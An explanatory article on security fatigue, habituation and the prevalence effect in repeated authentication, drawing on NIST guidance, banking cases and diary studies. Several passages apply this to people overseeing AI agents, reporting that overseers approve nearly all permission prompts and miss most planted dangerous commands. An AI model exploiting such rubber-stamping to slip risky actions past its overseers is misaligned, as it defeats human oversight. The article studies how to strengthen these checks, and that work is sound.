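# Security fatigue and habituation to repeated authentication demands

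## What repeated authentication asks of people, and how it can fail

Authentication means proving to a computer system that you are the person entitled to use it. People who work with computers do it many times a day, with passwords, phone codes, fingerprints and taps on a notification. Each demand usually makes sense alone, but together they can wear people down, which researchers call security fatigue, or become so familiar that people stop noticing what they are answering, which psychologists call habituation. Either way, the checks continue but provide less protection. The problem is about as old as the password, but it now also arises when people supervise AI systems. These supervisors face streams of requests for approval, and one way to guard the riskiest actions is to make them prove their identity again.

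### A clerk's day

A hypothetical accounts clerk opens her laptop at nine and types a PIN. A PIN belongs to one *factor*, or kind of proof of identity. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes digital identity guidelines for federal agencies, lists three factors: something you know, such as a PIN or password; something you have, such as a phone; and something you are, such as a fingerprint.

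Next she opens her work account in a browser, types her password and enters a six-digit code sent to her phone. The password is something she knows, and the code shows that she has the phone. This login opens a *session*, a continuing connection that lasts until she logs out or the system ends it. Her browser receives a secret, usually in a small file called a cookie, and sends it back with every later click, so she doesn't have to type her password for each page. NIST's *Session Management* describes sessions as preferable to constant demands for credentials because people who must keep presenting them look for workarounds, such as software that stores their PIN.

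Sessions have two time limits that run at the same time, because a user may walk away without logging out. The overall limit ends the session a fixed time after the user last proved their identity, even if they are still working. The inactivity limit ends it after a set period without activity. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* sets a maximum overall limit of 30 days for the least sensitive accounts. Where two factors are required, it recommends at most 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity. At the highest level, it recommends at most 12 hours overall and 15 minutes of inactivity.

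The clerk's firm follows the middle level. At eleven she returns from a 75-minute meeting, unlocks her laptop with her PIN, and must also enter her password. This is *re-authentication*, which means proving identity again during or after a session, usually because a time limit has run out. NIST defines its purpose as confirming that the person is still present and still intends to be logged in.

Firms set these limits themselves, and their choices vary widely. Microsoft's Entra ID, which handles workplace sign-ins, has a default of 90 days on a rolling window, but an administrator can cut that to an hour. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user signs in, edits a document for an hour, and then has to sign in again in the middle of the task. With a one-hour limit, someone working nine to five could have to sign in again seven times a day, while under the default they might go months without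 doing so. Microsoft defends the long window by arguing that people who learn to enter credentials "without thinking" may also enter them into a fraudulent prompt. This is the supplier's reasoning, not a measured effect.

When the clerk logs in to the payroll system after lunch, she gets a *push approval* instead of a code. This is a login request on her phone that she approves or denies with a tap. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes how the user enters a username and password, the login service signals an app on the user's phone, and the user accepts the notification that appears. Approving the request is just as quick when somebody else has triggered it by entering her stolen password. *Number matching* makes it harder to approve a stranger's login by mistake, because she must type into her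 phone a number shown on the login screen, and she cannot see the stranger's screen.

At half past three she has to pay a supplier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows at most five minutes of inactivity in online banking, so this morning's session has expired and she logs in again. Two minutes later she enters a payment of €18,400 and must prove her identity again before the bank sends the money. This is *step-up authentication*, a fresh or stronger proof of identity just before a sensitive action.

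*OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) describes one way for software to require a user to authenticate again. A program sends its request with a token, which carries or points to a record of when and how the user last logged in. If that login is too weak or too old for the request, the service rejects it and specifies the authentication method required, the maximum age of the login in seconds, or both. The user authenticates again, and the program repeats the request with a new token. One example sets the maximum age at five seconds, which in effect requires a new login on the spot. A short-lived token suits a single sensitive action, but a program that reuses it for routine work will prompt the user constantly. Bertocci and Campbell therefore suggest that the program keep the older token for routine work.

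Authenticating a customer only at login can leave the rest of the session exposed. In *Bank’s use of a single authentication code allowed scammer to slip through*, New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme describes a bank that accepted one code for everything a customer did in a session. A scammer used that one code to change a password and set up payments to a new payee, and the customer lost $9,300. The bank now requires another code for any payment above $2,000.

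The clerk authenticates to her own bank with a *passkey*, which replaces a password with a cryptographic key stored on a device. She unlocks it by touching her laptop's fingerprint sensor, though passkeys can also be unlocked by face or PIN. Her fingerprint never leaves the laptop. According to *Passkeys*, from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the technology, the server receives only confirmation that the check succeeded.

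### Presence and considered consent

Suppose a fraudster has changed the account number on the supplier's invoice. The clerk touches the sensor, the print matches, the key unlocks and the bank receives a valid signature. The bank would have received the same signature whether she had compared the account number with the supplier's file, glanced only at the amount, or talked to a colleague throughout. The fingerprint proves *presence*, which means that the right person is there, but not *considered consent*, which means that this person has looked at this particular action and chosen to allow it.

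NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* states that a process demonstrates authentication intent if the user has to respond explicitly to each request. The aim is to stop malicious software from using a key without its owner's knowledge. A face scan alone may not be enough, because a phone's camera can capture the owner's face while they are doing something else. When it isn't enough, the user must also press a button. Requiring a response rules out cases in which the user did nothing, but a user who pressed the button while looking out of the window would still pass.

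The European Commission's regulation on payments goes further. It requires payment providers to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and to tie the authentication code to both, so that changing either invalidates the code. This prevents an attacker from using a genuine approval for a different payment. It also lets the payer check the details, but can't ensure that the payer reads them.

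*Banking app prompt contained clear warnings that transaction was a scam* (2026), a case from the Banking Ombudsman Scheme, describes a customer who approved a prompt without reading it. Manuel had advertised an item online, and a supposed buyer led him to a fake postal site and a fake bank site, where he entered his card details. His real banking app then showed him a prompt with an overseas merchant and an amount in a foreign currency. Believing he was about to receive money, he approved it and paid $4,112 for a stranger's hotel booking in Dubai. The Scheme accepted that he had not authorised the payment but found that he had not taken reasonable care, so the bank owed him nothing. The app had established that Manuel was present, even though he had not read the prompt. It is unclear how much repetition contributed, because he was deceived about the prompt's purpose and the case record does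 not say how many prompts he had approved before.

### Fatigue, habituation and their neighbours

*Security fatigue* is a person's weariness of security demands, or reluctance to deal with them. This definition comes from an interview study that made the term widely known. NIST's *‘Security Fatigue’ Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* summarised the study in 2016. The fatigue can spread from one demand to others. For example, someone tired of passwords may abandon an online purchase because it requires a new account.

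*Habituation*, a narrower concept, is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus without any decision to ignore it. Even if the clerk is rested and conscientious, she may notice less of the approval box the fortieth time than the first. She may feel no resentment toward the box and sincerely report that she always checks it.

A *habit* is a learned action that a familiar cue triggers, whereas habituation is a decline in how much a person notices. For example, a user types her PIN out of habit as soon as the laptop screen lights up. Habits can serve security, as when she locks the screen every time she stands up. When she approves a request by reflex, both habit and habituation are probably involved, because she no longer takes in the request and taps the button automatically.

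Some people have thought about security and decided not to bother. Many of the interviewees in NIST's summary did not feel important enough for anyone to want their information, and some thought protecting it was the job of their bank or an online store. Such people may be alert and read every prompt in full. Fewer prompts might relieve people who are weary, and a prompt that looks different might get the attention of people who are habituated, but neither change gives a new reason to take care to someone who has concluded that no one would bother to attack them. In practice these states overlap, and the interviewees expressed both weariness and these arguments.

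### What goes wrong, and how to count it

Some people take *shortcuts*, meeting the demand with less effort than its designers intended. They reuse an old password, or let software store the PIN that was supposed to show they were present. NIST points out that storing the PIN this way removes the proof of intent and hides how recently the person authenticated.

Others *weaken the protection or switch it off*. The clerk ticks a "don't ask again" box, or her manager persuades the IT department to extend a one-hour limit to a month. Such a reduction is a failure when it removes a check that the organisation still needs and believes it has. Microsoft's case for its 90-day default shows that not every reduction does this.

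The remaining failure is *automatic approval*, in which the right person answers the demand in the prescribed way without considering the request. NIST no longer accepts a kind of phone approval in which the user compares a code on two screens and then taps to approve, because people may tap without comparing. An attacker who has a stolen password can exploit the same weakness by sending repeated requests. According to CISA, a user may then approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or in the belief that it is genuine. The annoyed user is fatigued and knows that something is odd, whereas the accidental tap looks more like habit or habituation, but the system logs the same approval for both.

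Careless approvals are hard to study because they look the same in the records as careful ones, whereas reused passwords and loosened settings leave traces that an investigator can count. Researchers therefore insert a *planted request*, a false or harmful one, and see whether people refuse it. The *catch rate* is the share of false or harmful requests that people refuse, so someone who receives twenty and refuses five has a catch rate of 25%. An ordinary approval rate does not measure this. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person approves 97% of them, and so does a careless person who refuses three at random. A high catch rate is not enough by itself either, since a person who refuses every request has a catch rate of 100% but gets no work done.

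### The overseer's version of the problem

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Before an action, it may show a *permission prompt*, which asks a person to allow that one action. This person, the *overseer*, usually answers with a click and no proof of identity. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's post about its programming agent, reports that users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day and approve 97% of the prompts. That figure alone proves little, but in a test where 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command, 143 (13.6%) refused it. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with the prompts switched off. Anthropic published these numbers in support of an automated check that now handles most approvals, though the company still advises people to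 review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

For those high-stakes actions, an organisation could demand step-up authentication instead of a click. For example, an overseer might have to use a passkey before an agent deletes a customer database. This would stop a passer-by at an unlocked laptop, as well as malicious software that can imitate a click but cannot supply a fingerprint. It is much less clear whether it would also make the overseer read the request, because touching a sensor takes about as long as clicking and may become just as automatic.

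Some existing rules and products already limit how often people must authenticate. The European Commission's regulation lets a payment provider skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to €30, provided that the payments since the last full check total no more than €100 or number no more than five. Microsoft lets administrators require a fresh sign-in every time for sensitive actions, but urges them to apply the setting to few applications, and it will not prompt a user more than once in five minutes. That interval allows for differences between clocks and is not based on a finding about attention. An overseer asked to authenticate again every five minutes would face nearly a hundred prompts in an eight-hour day. How often can an organisation make an overseer prove identity again before the response becomes a reflex?

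## Four explanations of why repetition weakens the response

Researchers have offered four explanations of why people respond less well to repeated security demands. People may run out of willingness to make the effort, judge that checking isn't worth their time, stop noticing a familiar request, or miss false requests because they are rare. All four may apply to the same person at the same time, but they predict different results from the same remedy.

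### Limited effort

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they expected compliance to have for themselves and for the organisation. The *compliance budget* is the limited effort a person will put into following an organisation's security rules before evading them. Beautement and colleagues found that compliance wanes beyond this threshold. They advised managers to budget this effort like money and use it where compliance matters most.

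The effort includes more than the time a demand takes. In her slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse also lists physical and mental work, delay, failed attempts and restarting an interrupted task. Typing a password takes the clerk equally long before she starts work and halfway down a column of figures, but in the second case she also has to find her place again. Sasse adds that perceived effort matters more than measured effort, and that the load accumulates over tasks. Employees may therefore resist a single fingerprint check because of months of earlier password changes. In one example in the slides, logging in takes 30 minutes a day and updating passwords takes two hours a month. Some employees respond by using "mouse-jigglers" or nodding toy birds to keep the computer active so that the screen never locks.

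Critics object that a threshold makes compliance look all or nothing. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found a response between obeying and giving up, in which employees who thought they could not follow a policy and still do their jobs devised their own protection, usually out of sight of the security staff. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. The interviewees had volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may be more conscientious than their colleagues, and people tend to describe their own behaviour favourably. Even so, the workarounds are hard to explain if effort simply collapses.

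The reply is that people who build a workaround are still economising, because they keep the part of the protection that seems worth the trouble and drop the rest. In the same interviews, 19 people said they behaved securely because a rule took little effort or was part of something they already had to do, such as clearing a desk that someone else might use tomorrow. That fits the idea of a budget, but nobody has a unit for measuring one, so managers tend to discover the limit only after staff have passed it. The account also explains evasion better than inattention. It can explain why an overseer who has run out of patience might look for a way around step-up authentication, but not whether an overseer who still complies is reading the requests.

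### Reasoned neglect

Even people who could make the effort may have good reason not to. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users who ignore security advice are often making a sound economic choice, because the advice burdens everyone every day while only a few people suffer the attack. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours clearing up. This averages just under one second per user per day, so a daily precaution that takes longer wastes more time than the attack does.

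Herley applied the same reasoning to phishing, in which a fake website collects people's passwords. He estimated that it caught 0.37% of users a year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average user loses 2.22 minutes a year. Reading web addresses carefully for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long as it would save even if it stopped every attack.

His general rule is that advice does more good than harm only if it costs less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in the chance of suffering it. For a single request, the rule becomes:

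p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the request is false, L is the loss if it goes through, d is the chance that checking reveals a false request, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose L is $1,000, checking always reveals a false request (d = 1), and each check takes ten seconds of a person's time at $40 an hour, so c is about $0.11. A check is then worth $1 on average if one request in 1,000 is false, but only $0.01 if one in 100,000 is. Checking is worth its cost only when more than about one request in 9,000 is false.

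A prompt that shows too few details makes d small. If checking exposes only one false request in ten, the break-even point moves to one in 900, and at d = 0 checking is never worthwhile. Showing the payee and the amount, as European payment rules require, makes careful checking possible and more worthwhile.

The loss may also fall on someone other than the person checking. Herley points to a US rule, Regulation E, which limits a bank customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it, even if the customer was careless. If one request in 1,000 is false, a check is then worth five cents to the customer and costs eleven. The bank would lose the other $950, so each check is worth 95 cents to the bank and costs it nothing. The customer is therefore right to skip a check that the bank is right to want. The calculation was very different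 for Manuel, who had to bear his whole loss in the New Zealand case. An overseer who approves the deletion of a customer database might lose an afternoon or a job, while the firm and its customers lose the data.

Herley did not conclude that the advice was bad. He wrote that strong passwords are better than weak ones, and he complained that data on how often attacks succeed barely existed. His estimates are averages over the whole population, so they are a poor guide to the risk for someone whom attackers single out, or to the cost of an unusually expensive mistake. With $20,000 at stake, the same ten-second check is worth the time even if only one request in 180,000 is false. Step-up authentication guards such actions, so reasoned neglect is harder to justify there than at an ordinary login, at least for someone who shares in the loss.

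The main objection is that people answering a prompt do not do these sums. They do not know p, and researchers at University College London argue in *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (Bentham's Gaze, 2020) that people settle for what is good enough and use rules of thumb instead of optimising. But behaviour can reflect benefits and drawbacks without any calculation. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (2024) gives the example of *Mimosa*, a plant that closes its leaflets when touched. Closed leaflets interfere with photosynthesis, and after repeated harmless touches, as in rain, the plant reopens them. A person who learns that "this box is always fine" may arrive at the economical answer in a similar way.

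The difference shows when conditions change suddenly. Once a thief has the clerk's password, the next push request may well be fraudulent. A clerk who weighed the odds each time would look hard at a request that arrived when she wasn't logging in, while one who followed the rule of thumb would approve it as usual.

### Habituation

In psychology, habituation is a form of learning with well-studied properties. When a bell rings near a cat, the cat may turn its head, but it becomes less likely to do so with each further ring. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may turn to the bell again. Davis and Egger use this example in their encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* to show that the cat has learned to disregard the bell, rather than gone deaf or tired its neck.

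Davis and Egger set out the nine features of habituation that Thompson and Spencer listed in 1966 after reviewing experiments on many species. The response usually falls along a negative exponential curve, so most of the loss comes early. For illustration, if each prompt removed 20% of the remaining attention, the fifth prompt would get 41% of the original attention and the eleventh 11%. The decline is faster or deeper when stimuli are weak or close together. Very strong stimuli may cause no decline.

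A pause lets the response recover, but after several rounds of decline and recovery each new decline comes faster. Further exposure after the response has disappeared delays its recovery. By this account, if an overseer has already stopped reading prompts, clicking through another fifty would make their attention slower to recover.

The decline also spreads to similar stimuli. A clerk who has dismissed hundreds of cookie notices may partly overlook a payment prompt that resembles them, even the first time it appears. A new and usually strong stimulus can restore the response to the old one, as the mouse did for the bell. Repetition weakens this effect too, so a flashing border would probably work better in its first week than in its tenth.

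*Habituation revisited* (Rankin and colleagues, 2009) substantially changed only a few of these features and added a tenth, long-term habituation. Some patterns of repetition have effects that last for hours, days or weeks, according to the summary of the revised list in *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014). A night's rest may therefore not restore an overseer's original response.

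An experiment on rats complicates the apparent implication that an organisation should space its requests out. Davis found in 1970 that rats startled less and less at a repeated stimulus, and that the decline was quicker when the intervals were short. When he later tested all the rats at the same interval, those that had experienced long intervals showed the greater lasting decline. Davis and Egger take this as a reason to distinguish what an animal does during the repetitions from what it learns from them. If people respond the same way, they might look more carefully at each weekly prompt than at each hourly one, yet the same number of weekly prompts could teach them more lastingly to ignore the request. A rat's startle reflex is very different from a person's decision to approve a payment, so the experiment raises doubt about longer gaps without showing that they fail.

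The main objection to the habituation account is that much of the classic work concerns reflexes, whereas approving a payment is a deliberate act. Repetition also doesn't weaken the approval itself, since a practised user taps the button more readily than a beginner. But habituation only has to explain why users stop taking in the text, because habit explains the tap. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found support for that loss of attention in brain and eye-tracking measurements, at least for security warnings.

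*Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can depend on the setting in which it developed, which suggests it is less simple than the 1966 list implies. If this holds for prompts, a request that the clerk ignores at her desk might catch her attention on a train. Step-up authentication is partly protected from habituation if it is rare and strongly interrupts work. But if the overseer also uses the same fingerprint sensor to unlock the laptop and open a password manager, the step-up request calls for a gesture that is already routine.

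### Rare targets

Someone who is rested, motivated and looking straight at a false request may still approve it because nearly all the earlier requests were genuine. Psychologists use the term *prevalence effect* for people's tendency to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

Participants in an experiment on email security each handled 300 messages in a simulated clerical job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages (3, 15 or 60 attacks). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. Each halving of the rate therefore lowers accuracy by about the same amount, so going from 2% to 1% lowers it about as much as going from 20% to 10%. The curve cannot continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot fall below zero,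 and it cannot reliably predict the catch rate at one attack in 100,000.

People may respond less partly because they reasonably expect requests to be genuine. Suppose all false requests and 2% of genuine ones have an odd-looking sender. If 20% of all requests are false, a request with an odd sender is false 93% of the time. If only 1% are false, the figure drops to 34%, and a person who approves the request anyway will usually be right. People may also stop searching sooner when they almost never find anything. In both cases they still see the prompt clearly, which distinguishes this explanation from habituation.

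The experiment implies that when an automated filter removes most attacks, the person behind it becomes more likely to miss each one that gets through. The filter can still reduce the total number of missed attacks. For example, if it cuts attacks from 60 to 3 and the person's catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, missed attacks fall from 6 to 1.5. But it would be dangerous to count on the person to catch 90% of the remaining attacks. An attacker could also exploit the effect by keeping attacks rare.

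An automated check placed in front of an overseer of AI agents could raise or lower the share of bad requests the overseer sees. If the check blocks bad requests itself, that share falls. If it handles the safe requests and passes on only the doubtful ones, the share rises and, according to this explanation, the overseer should catch more.

One objection is that the experiment mixes rarity with lack of practice. Participants at the 1% rate had seen at most two attacks before their last one, whereas those at 20% had seen dozens, so the 1% group may have done worse because they had not learned what an attack looked like. In ordinary work the two nearly always go together, since people who seldom receive false requests also get little practice at spotting them. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. If lack of practice lowers the catch rate, a training session beforehand might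 be enough, but if rarity itself lowers it, people have to keep receiving false requests.

### What each explanation predicts

The four accounts draw on interviews about office rules, estimates about consumer advice, experiments on reflexes, and a simulated inbox, not on studies of step-up authentication. Their predictions about step-up authentication are therefore inferences, and some depend on exactly how an organisation applies the remedy.

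A quicker gesture, such as a fingerprint instead of a password, shortens answering but not reading, so c in the formula stays the same. Longer gaps between requests change the odds that a request is false only if the organisation chooses which requests to drop. If it drops half of all requests at random, one in 1,000 is still false, but if it drops the same number of only harmless ones, the share rises to about one in 500.

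Planted requests can make checking worthwhile for a person who has nothing to lose from a real attack. If one request in 200 is planted, and missing it means an hour of retraining that the clerk would pay $40 to avoid, each check is worth 20 cents to her and costs her 11 cents. If missing one had no consequence, a purely calculating clerk would behave as before. If the rare-target account is right, her catch rate should rise even without a consequence, because false requests would be less rare.

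| Explanation | Quicker gesture | Longer gaps between requests | Changing appearance | Occasional planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited effort | Helps, because each request costs less | Helps, because the total load falls | Harms slightly, because each new layout takes effort | Harm if they add much to the load |
| Reasoned neglect | No change in checking | Help only if the dropped requests are mostly harmless | No change, unless false requests become easier to spot | Help if missing one has a cost for the person |
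| Habituation | No help, and harm if it leads to more frequent requests | Help at each request, with an uncertain lasting effect | Helps until the changes become familiar | Little help, because they look like the rest, though news of a miss may briefly restore attention |
| Rare targets | No change | Help only if the share of false requests rises | Little or no change | Help, because false requests become less rare |

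## Diaries and interviews about the daily burden

People can report some of what these explanations describe, such as the effort a login takes and what they do to avoid it. Researchers have therefore asked office workers to record every login as it happened, then interviewed them about the entries. Most of these workers were typing passwords to get into a computer or service. Their complaints about being interrupted also apply to step-up authentication, but their complaints about passwords apply much less.

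### One day at NIST

In *Authentication Diary Study*, Steves, Chisnell and colleagues (2014) asked NIST employees to record, for 24 hours, every time they had to prove their identity to a person or a system. For each entry, employees were asked to note the time, the device, any memory aid, any problem, and their frustration from 1 to 5. Interviews followed within a month. The study's summary lists 25 participants, which includes everyone who volunteered. Of these, 23 returned usable diaries, and 22 of them gave an interview. The companion paper, *The Great Authentication Fatigue* (Sasse, Steves and colleagues, 2014), reports 23 participants.

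The diaries record 528 authentications, an average of 23 per person, ranging from 4 to 40. The true number was probably higher, because NIST had partial *single sign-on*, in which one login opens several services, and nobody noticed the logins it performed in the background. Seven of the 20 people who recorded anything on the NIST campus also did not record showing a badge to the guard at the gate.

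Even so, several participants were surprised at how few logins they had recorded, and many had asked for extra forms beforehand. Keeping the diary cannot explain the gap between the logins they expected and those they recorded, because it led a few people to lock their screens more conscientiously than usual, which would have raised the count. Steves and colleagues suggest that bad memories make the load feel heavier than it is. For example, while a major section of the network was down, one participant had spent about three hours discovering that a restored device had reverted to a very old password.

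The 15-minute screen lock was among the most frequent complaints in the interviews, with ten participants saying it frustrated them even when the login worked. The lock responded only to the keyboard and mouse, so it could shut out someone who was reading or thinking at the desk. One participant described having to "set a timer in your head" to touch the computer about every ten minutes, which is itself a distraction. Yet the 42 recorded logins to local computers had an average frustration rating of only 1.69, probably because each rating covered a single login, while participants were complaining about the accumulated burden. Their complaints fit the idea of a limited budget of effort better than the individual ratings do.

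The ratings are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Online banking averaged 3.50 and disk encryption 2.80, though nobody had a problem with either, and those averages come from only five and eight logins respectively. One participant averaged 4.67 with one problem in 24 logins, and another averaged 2.63 with eight problems in 34. The form labelled the middle of the scale "neutral", but some participants seem to have used the numbers as amounts of frustration, so that a 3 meant more frustration than a 2 and was not neutral. The nearest thing to step-up authentication was privileged access to an operating system, which averaged 3.00 over three logins, too few to support a conclusion.

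Frustration rose with the number of items a person had to supply, such as a username, a password and a code. It averaged 1.58 for one item, 1.62 for two, 2.25 for three and 2.36 for four. Logins with three items failed less often than logins with one (6.67% against 8.20%), so failures do not explain why they were more frustrating. A step-up check that needs one touch should therefore annoy people less than one that needs a password and a code.

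### The wall of disruption

Steves and colleagues describe authentication as a *wall of disruption* between a person and their task. The person has to stop the task, recall or find the password, enter it, and then resume. The disruption is greater when people have trouble retrieving what they need to log in, can't control when they have to do it, face complicated rules, or have to spend a long time on it.

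One participant told Sasse and colleagues about leaving the computer to fetch a code-generating token from a bag. Someone started a conversation in the hallway, and by the time the participant came to log in, the message they meant to write had become "a little more fuzzy". Another described giving presentations to 150 people. When the screensaver came on, the speaker had to log in, restart the presentation and find the right place among 120 slides while the audience watched.

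According to task-switching research cited by Sasse and colleagues, the after-effects last 20 to 30 minutes. The diaries cannot confirm this because they contain no timings of the work that followed a login. The loss of concentration must be slight or follow only a minority of logins, since 23 complete losses of 20 minutes would add up to more than seven and a half hours.

To compare logins, Steves and colleagues also scored each one from −5 (extreme disruption) to +5 (none). Where a participant had rated their own frustration, that rating made up 20% of the score. An interviewer's judgement of the effect on the task made up 30%, and a formula supplied the rest. By this measure, 88% of the logins were mildly disruptive, 8% moderately and 4% very. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the values behind these proportions without data on how disruptive each component is. The published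 rules also add a point for a small slip such as a mistyped password, so a login with a typing error counts as less disruptive than one without. The interviews are therefore better evidence for the wall than the scores.

With a fingerprint, people do not have to remember or type anything, but they still have to leave their task and return to it at a time someone else chose. Step-up authentication has one advantage over the screen lock, because the request concerns the task the person is already doing.

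### Shortcuts and abandoned work

NIST's staff coped mainly by making logins require less thought. Sixteen of the 23 participants kept a record of their passwords, 11 of them on paper. Twelve let a browser or another program store passwords, and five used a password manager. Others kept the same base password and changed a character or two at each renewal, or used one password for as many systems as would accept it. Since passwords expired at different intervals, many people renewed all of them whenever the shortest-lived one expired. One participant estimated that this took between half an hour and a whole day.

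Not all of this weakened the protection. A password manager keeps its contents encrypted, and NIST's rules allowed people to write passwords down if they kept them safe. Reusing a fixed stem is riskier because, although the new password satisfies the expiry rule, anyone who has seen the old one can guess at it. Steves and colleagues infer that people were following the letter of the rules without considering their purpose.

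Other participants rearranged their work. They saved up tasks that needed the same system so they could log in once, or logged in well before they expected an urgent request. One said that if they thought of an email to send after hours, they usually left it until the next day because it wasn't worth fetching the token. Two people gave up their NIST laptops because of the extra login for the encrypted disk. Some worked from home less or checked email less often when away, and two avoided travelling. One no longer developed software with people at other institutions because security restrictions made transferring the code too hard. Sasse and colleagues add that people who refused a laptop were out of reach on business trips, so their co-workers waited days for replies.

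An organisation that looked only for broken rules would miss these effects. The compliance budget predicts that people will evade demands once they have had enough, but these employees mostly kept complying and did less work. Steves and colleagues explain that participants felt too invested in NIST's security to compromise it. They may be right, but some of the researchers asking the questions worked for NIST, and an employee would more readily admit to postponing an email than to breaking a rule. Participants could hand in their diaries in unmarked envelopes, but the interviews did not offer the same anonymity.

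Someone overseeing AI agents could respond to step-up authentication in the same way, letting requests pile up and approving them together after a single check. This would reduce interruptions but leave less attention for each request.

### Two employers with different rules

*The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies*, by Inglesant and Sasse, compared staff at a university and a financial company. Such a comparison can help show which rules cause the trouble, which a study of one workplace on one day cannot do. Between December 2008 and August 2009, 32 staff kept password diaries for four or five working days, producing 982 usable entries, and then gave interviews.

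Both employers required passwords to mix character types and be changed regularly. University passwords expired after four months, but a new one could not resemble any of the previous twelve. The company's passwords expired after 90 days, but staff could get away with a small change. At the university, 9 of the 15 participants admitted to writing their main password down, at least for the first few days or if they seldom used it. None of the 17 at the company wrote down their computer or network password.

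The company demanded changes more often, so frequency alone does not explain the difference. Having to invent and learn something new each time probably matters more. The comparison is imperfect, because 12 of the company's 17 participants belonged to a security team. The lenient rule also allowed weak passwords. At least three of the five participants outside that team described passwords that would be easy to guess, such as an object on the desk followed by a number, and thought them secure or fairly secure.

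Forgetting a password at the university could mean losing up to two hours, because a reset took that long to reach every system. One participant kept putting off a compulsory password change for fear of losing that time.

The company's diaries also contain 317 screen unlocks, by far the most common kind of entry. Participants did not find them a large interruption, because they were usually coming back from a break. NIST's staff resented much the same demand. Timing probably explains the difference, since the company's employees locked their own screens when they left their desks, whereas NIST's computers also locked while people were still working. If so, counting prompts per day does not fully measure the burden, and limiting the number of prompts would not be enough to keep the burden down.

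Step-up authentication comes at a less convenient moment, just before an action takes effect. The closest parallel in these diaries is the password that participants put on a file before sending it to someone. This was often the last obstacle to finishing an urgent job, such as a monthly report. People used the first word they saw or thought of, in one case the name on a passing truck, and emailed the password to the recipient. The parallel is loose because they were choosing a password rather than proving who they were. But an overseer who has one more approval to give before a long job can run would feel just as rushed to finish.

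### Weariness in interviews about something else

*Security Fatigue*, published in 2016 by Stanton, Theofanos, Spickard Prettyman and Furman, reports the interview study behind NIST's definition of security fatigue. The interviews covered how people understood online security in general. According to a press report carried by BreachExchange, a security mailing list, the 40 interviews took place from January to March 2011 in the Washington area and central Pennsylvania. No question mentioned fatigue, yet more than half of the interviewees alluded to it. One interviewee, quoted in NIST's summary, said, "I get tired of remembering my username and passwords."

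These remarks were unprompted, which makes them more convincing than a yes to the question "Are you tired of passwords?" would be. The count is uncertain, though, because some tired people may not have mentioned their fatigue without being asked, and the researchers had to decide which remarks amounted to fatigue. The sample cannot give a rate for the general population, and the interviews took place long before passkeys.

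According to NIST's summary, people who face more security decisions than they can manage become weary, which leads to resignation and a sense of lost control. They then avoid decisions, choose the easiest option, act on impulse or fail to follow the rules. This sequence is an interpretation. Theofanos told ASIS, an association of security professionals, that the team first noticed resignation, loss of control, fatalism and avoidance of decisions, and then realised that these were the characteristics of security fatigue. If the researchers identified fatigue partly by resignation, the same interviews cannot show that fatigue causes resignation. The evidence for a link to risky behaviour is also weak, because it comes from self-reports rather than records of behaviour.

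The team recommends giving people fewer security decisions, making the right action simple, and designing for consistency. Consistency saves effort, but it also encourages habituation, so it may backfire.

A questionnaire could measure weariness by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. *Study: 'Security Fatigue' May Weaken Digital Defenses*, a University at Albany news article about employees, describes fatigue that appears as both emotional exhaustion and disengagement from security practices. A useful scale would have to score these separately, because someone who has decided that checking isn't worth the time is disengaged without being exhausted. People who have stopped noticing the prompts might score low on both.

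### What passkeys and single sign-on change

These diaries predate passkeys, but they indicate which complaints passkeys would remove. NIST's staff recorded 48 problems, and 41 of them involved remembering, finding, entering or changing a password or username. Half of the 48 problems were typing errors. Passkey users have nothing to type except perhaps a PIN, and they don't have to invent a new password every 90 days.

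Fingerprint readers lose much of their benefit if users still have to maintain a password. Four NIST participants used fingerprint readers for 16 logins, but the readers were only a front end to the old password system. The password still expired, and people who never typed it had to look it up to change it. One participant had to apply moisturiser before the reader would recognise their finger, and when that failed, they could not remember the password.

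Authentication methods other than fingerprints fail this way too. For *A Study of Authentication in Daily Life*, Mare, Baker and Gummeson (2016) gave 26 people a wearable digital diary to log every kind of authentication, from passwords and fingerprints to badges and car keys. Many of these methods rejected the right person 3% to 12% of the time. For someone who authenticates 23 times a day, as the average NIST participant did, that is roughly one to three rejections daily. Newer sensors may do better. Mare and colleagues also found that habits and opinions varied so much that no single solution was likely to please everyone, which is a reason to distrust any average figure for how much authentication people will tolerate.

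Single sign-on removes logins instead of shortening them. Inglesant and Sasse distinguish it from using one password for many services. At the university, people had to retype the same password for each service and after each timeout, which was a major source of frustration for those who used several services. At the company, one login opened most services. NIST's participants also wanted single sign-on, and one would gladly have learned a 20-digit password to get it. Another pointed out that an attacker who got that password would have access to everything.

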